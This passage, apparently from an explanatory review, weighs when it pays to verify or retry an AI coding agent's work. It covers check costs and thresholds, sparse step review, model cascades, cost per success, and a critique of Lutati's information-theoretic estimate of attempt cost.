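In the engineer's example, the threshold is 25% if a failure does no damage, 70% if the damage is 60, and 94% if it is 500. She therefore needs a good forecast most when the agent's actions are irreversible. She can reduce the damage, *D*, by having the agent work on a copy of the database first.

A time-consuming check also raises the threshold. If the engineer has to read a patch line by line, raising the cost of an attempt from 10 to 24, the threshold for a harmless task goes from 25% to 60%.

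Some quick checks miss important errors. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that extracts the date, account number and total from an invoice. A program can confirm that the date is valid and the total is a number, but a wrong account number would still pass. Software tests have the same limitation, since a patch can pass every test and still break something they don't cover. A team should therefore measure both how many results the check accepts and how many of those are wrong.

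Checking an agent's work more often does not necessarily improve results. The system in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reviewed only 3.43% of a coding agent's steps and raised the agent's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2%, while increasing cost by 9%. Reviewing every step added substantial cost without consistent gains.

When runs are long, failed attempts waste a lot of time. In the cascade that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the average repair took 84.5 minutes, compared with 41.6 for the large model alone. Stopping the small model after 30 minutes reduced the average to 65.5. The delay hardly matters if the agent works overnight, but it would matter a great deal if customers could not log in.

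*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models users who give up when the delay outweighs the likely benefit, and finds that a cascade is rarely the provider's best policy. It compares models by cost per success, *c*/*p*. A model that costs 1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs 5 per success. A model that costs 3 and succeeds 75% of the time costs 4 per success, so it is the better one to start with. But this measure assumes that every retry has the same chance as the first attempt. If the chance falls from 50% to 17% after a failure, as in the illustration above, persisting with the same agent costs much more than *c*/*p*.

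### Estimating the cost of an attempt

Whether to start a long run depends on what it will cost, which is usually unknown in advance. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, proposes to estimate the cost of finding a solution as

(information needed ÷ information gained per step) × cost per step.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, finding it takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one place. If each test takes three minutes and rules out half of the remaining places, the estimate is 10 tests, or 30 minutes. If each test provides only a tenth of a bit, the estimate is 100 tests, or five hours.

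Lutati proves that the estimate is a lower limit on the average number of steps, as long as no later step is expected to gain more than the first. The upper limit depends on how small the gains become. In the example, if they fall from 1 bit to a tenth of a bit, the lower limit is 10 steps and the upper limit is at least 200. An estimate above the budget is therefore a reason not to start, but an estimate below it does not show that the agent will finish in time. Given the most that any one step can reveal and the smallest gain expected from any step, Lutati can also calculate a number of steps that is enough for the agent to finish with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

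Lutati tested the formula on two small problems. In one, a language model had to find the slope of a line from noisy measurements. The model needed more steps than predicted, and the gap grew with the noise. In the other, a search program had to colour 750 networks of 8 to 15 points with three colours so that connected points differed. The predictions never exceeded the actual number of steps, but the average prediction always equalled the number of points. Any method has to colour every point, so this minimum is obvious without the theory. Lutati also removed the networks that had no solution, so the test could not show whether the formula recognizes an impossible task.

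The information needed is hard even to define. Lutati's formal definition measures the uncertainty about whether a candidate is a solution, which is at most one bit. Finding a fault that could be in any of 1,024 places takes 10 bits, but the definition gives about 0.01. This value shrinks as solutions become rarer, although the paper states that rare solutions require more information.

An engineer would also need to know how much the agent will learn from each step. Lutati's procedure simulates the possible results of every action using a statistical model of the problem. Such a model is easy to build for the slope of a line, but for the authentication fault it would have to predict what the agent might learn from each log file and test. The engineer could estimate how much the agent learns per step by watching it work for a while, but she would have to start the attempt to do so.
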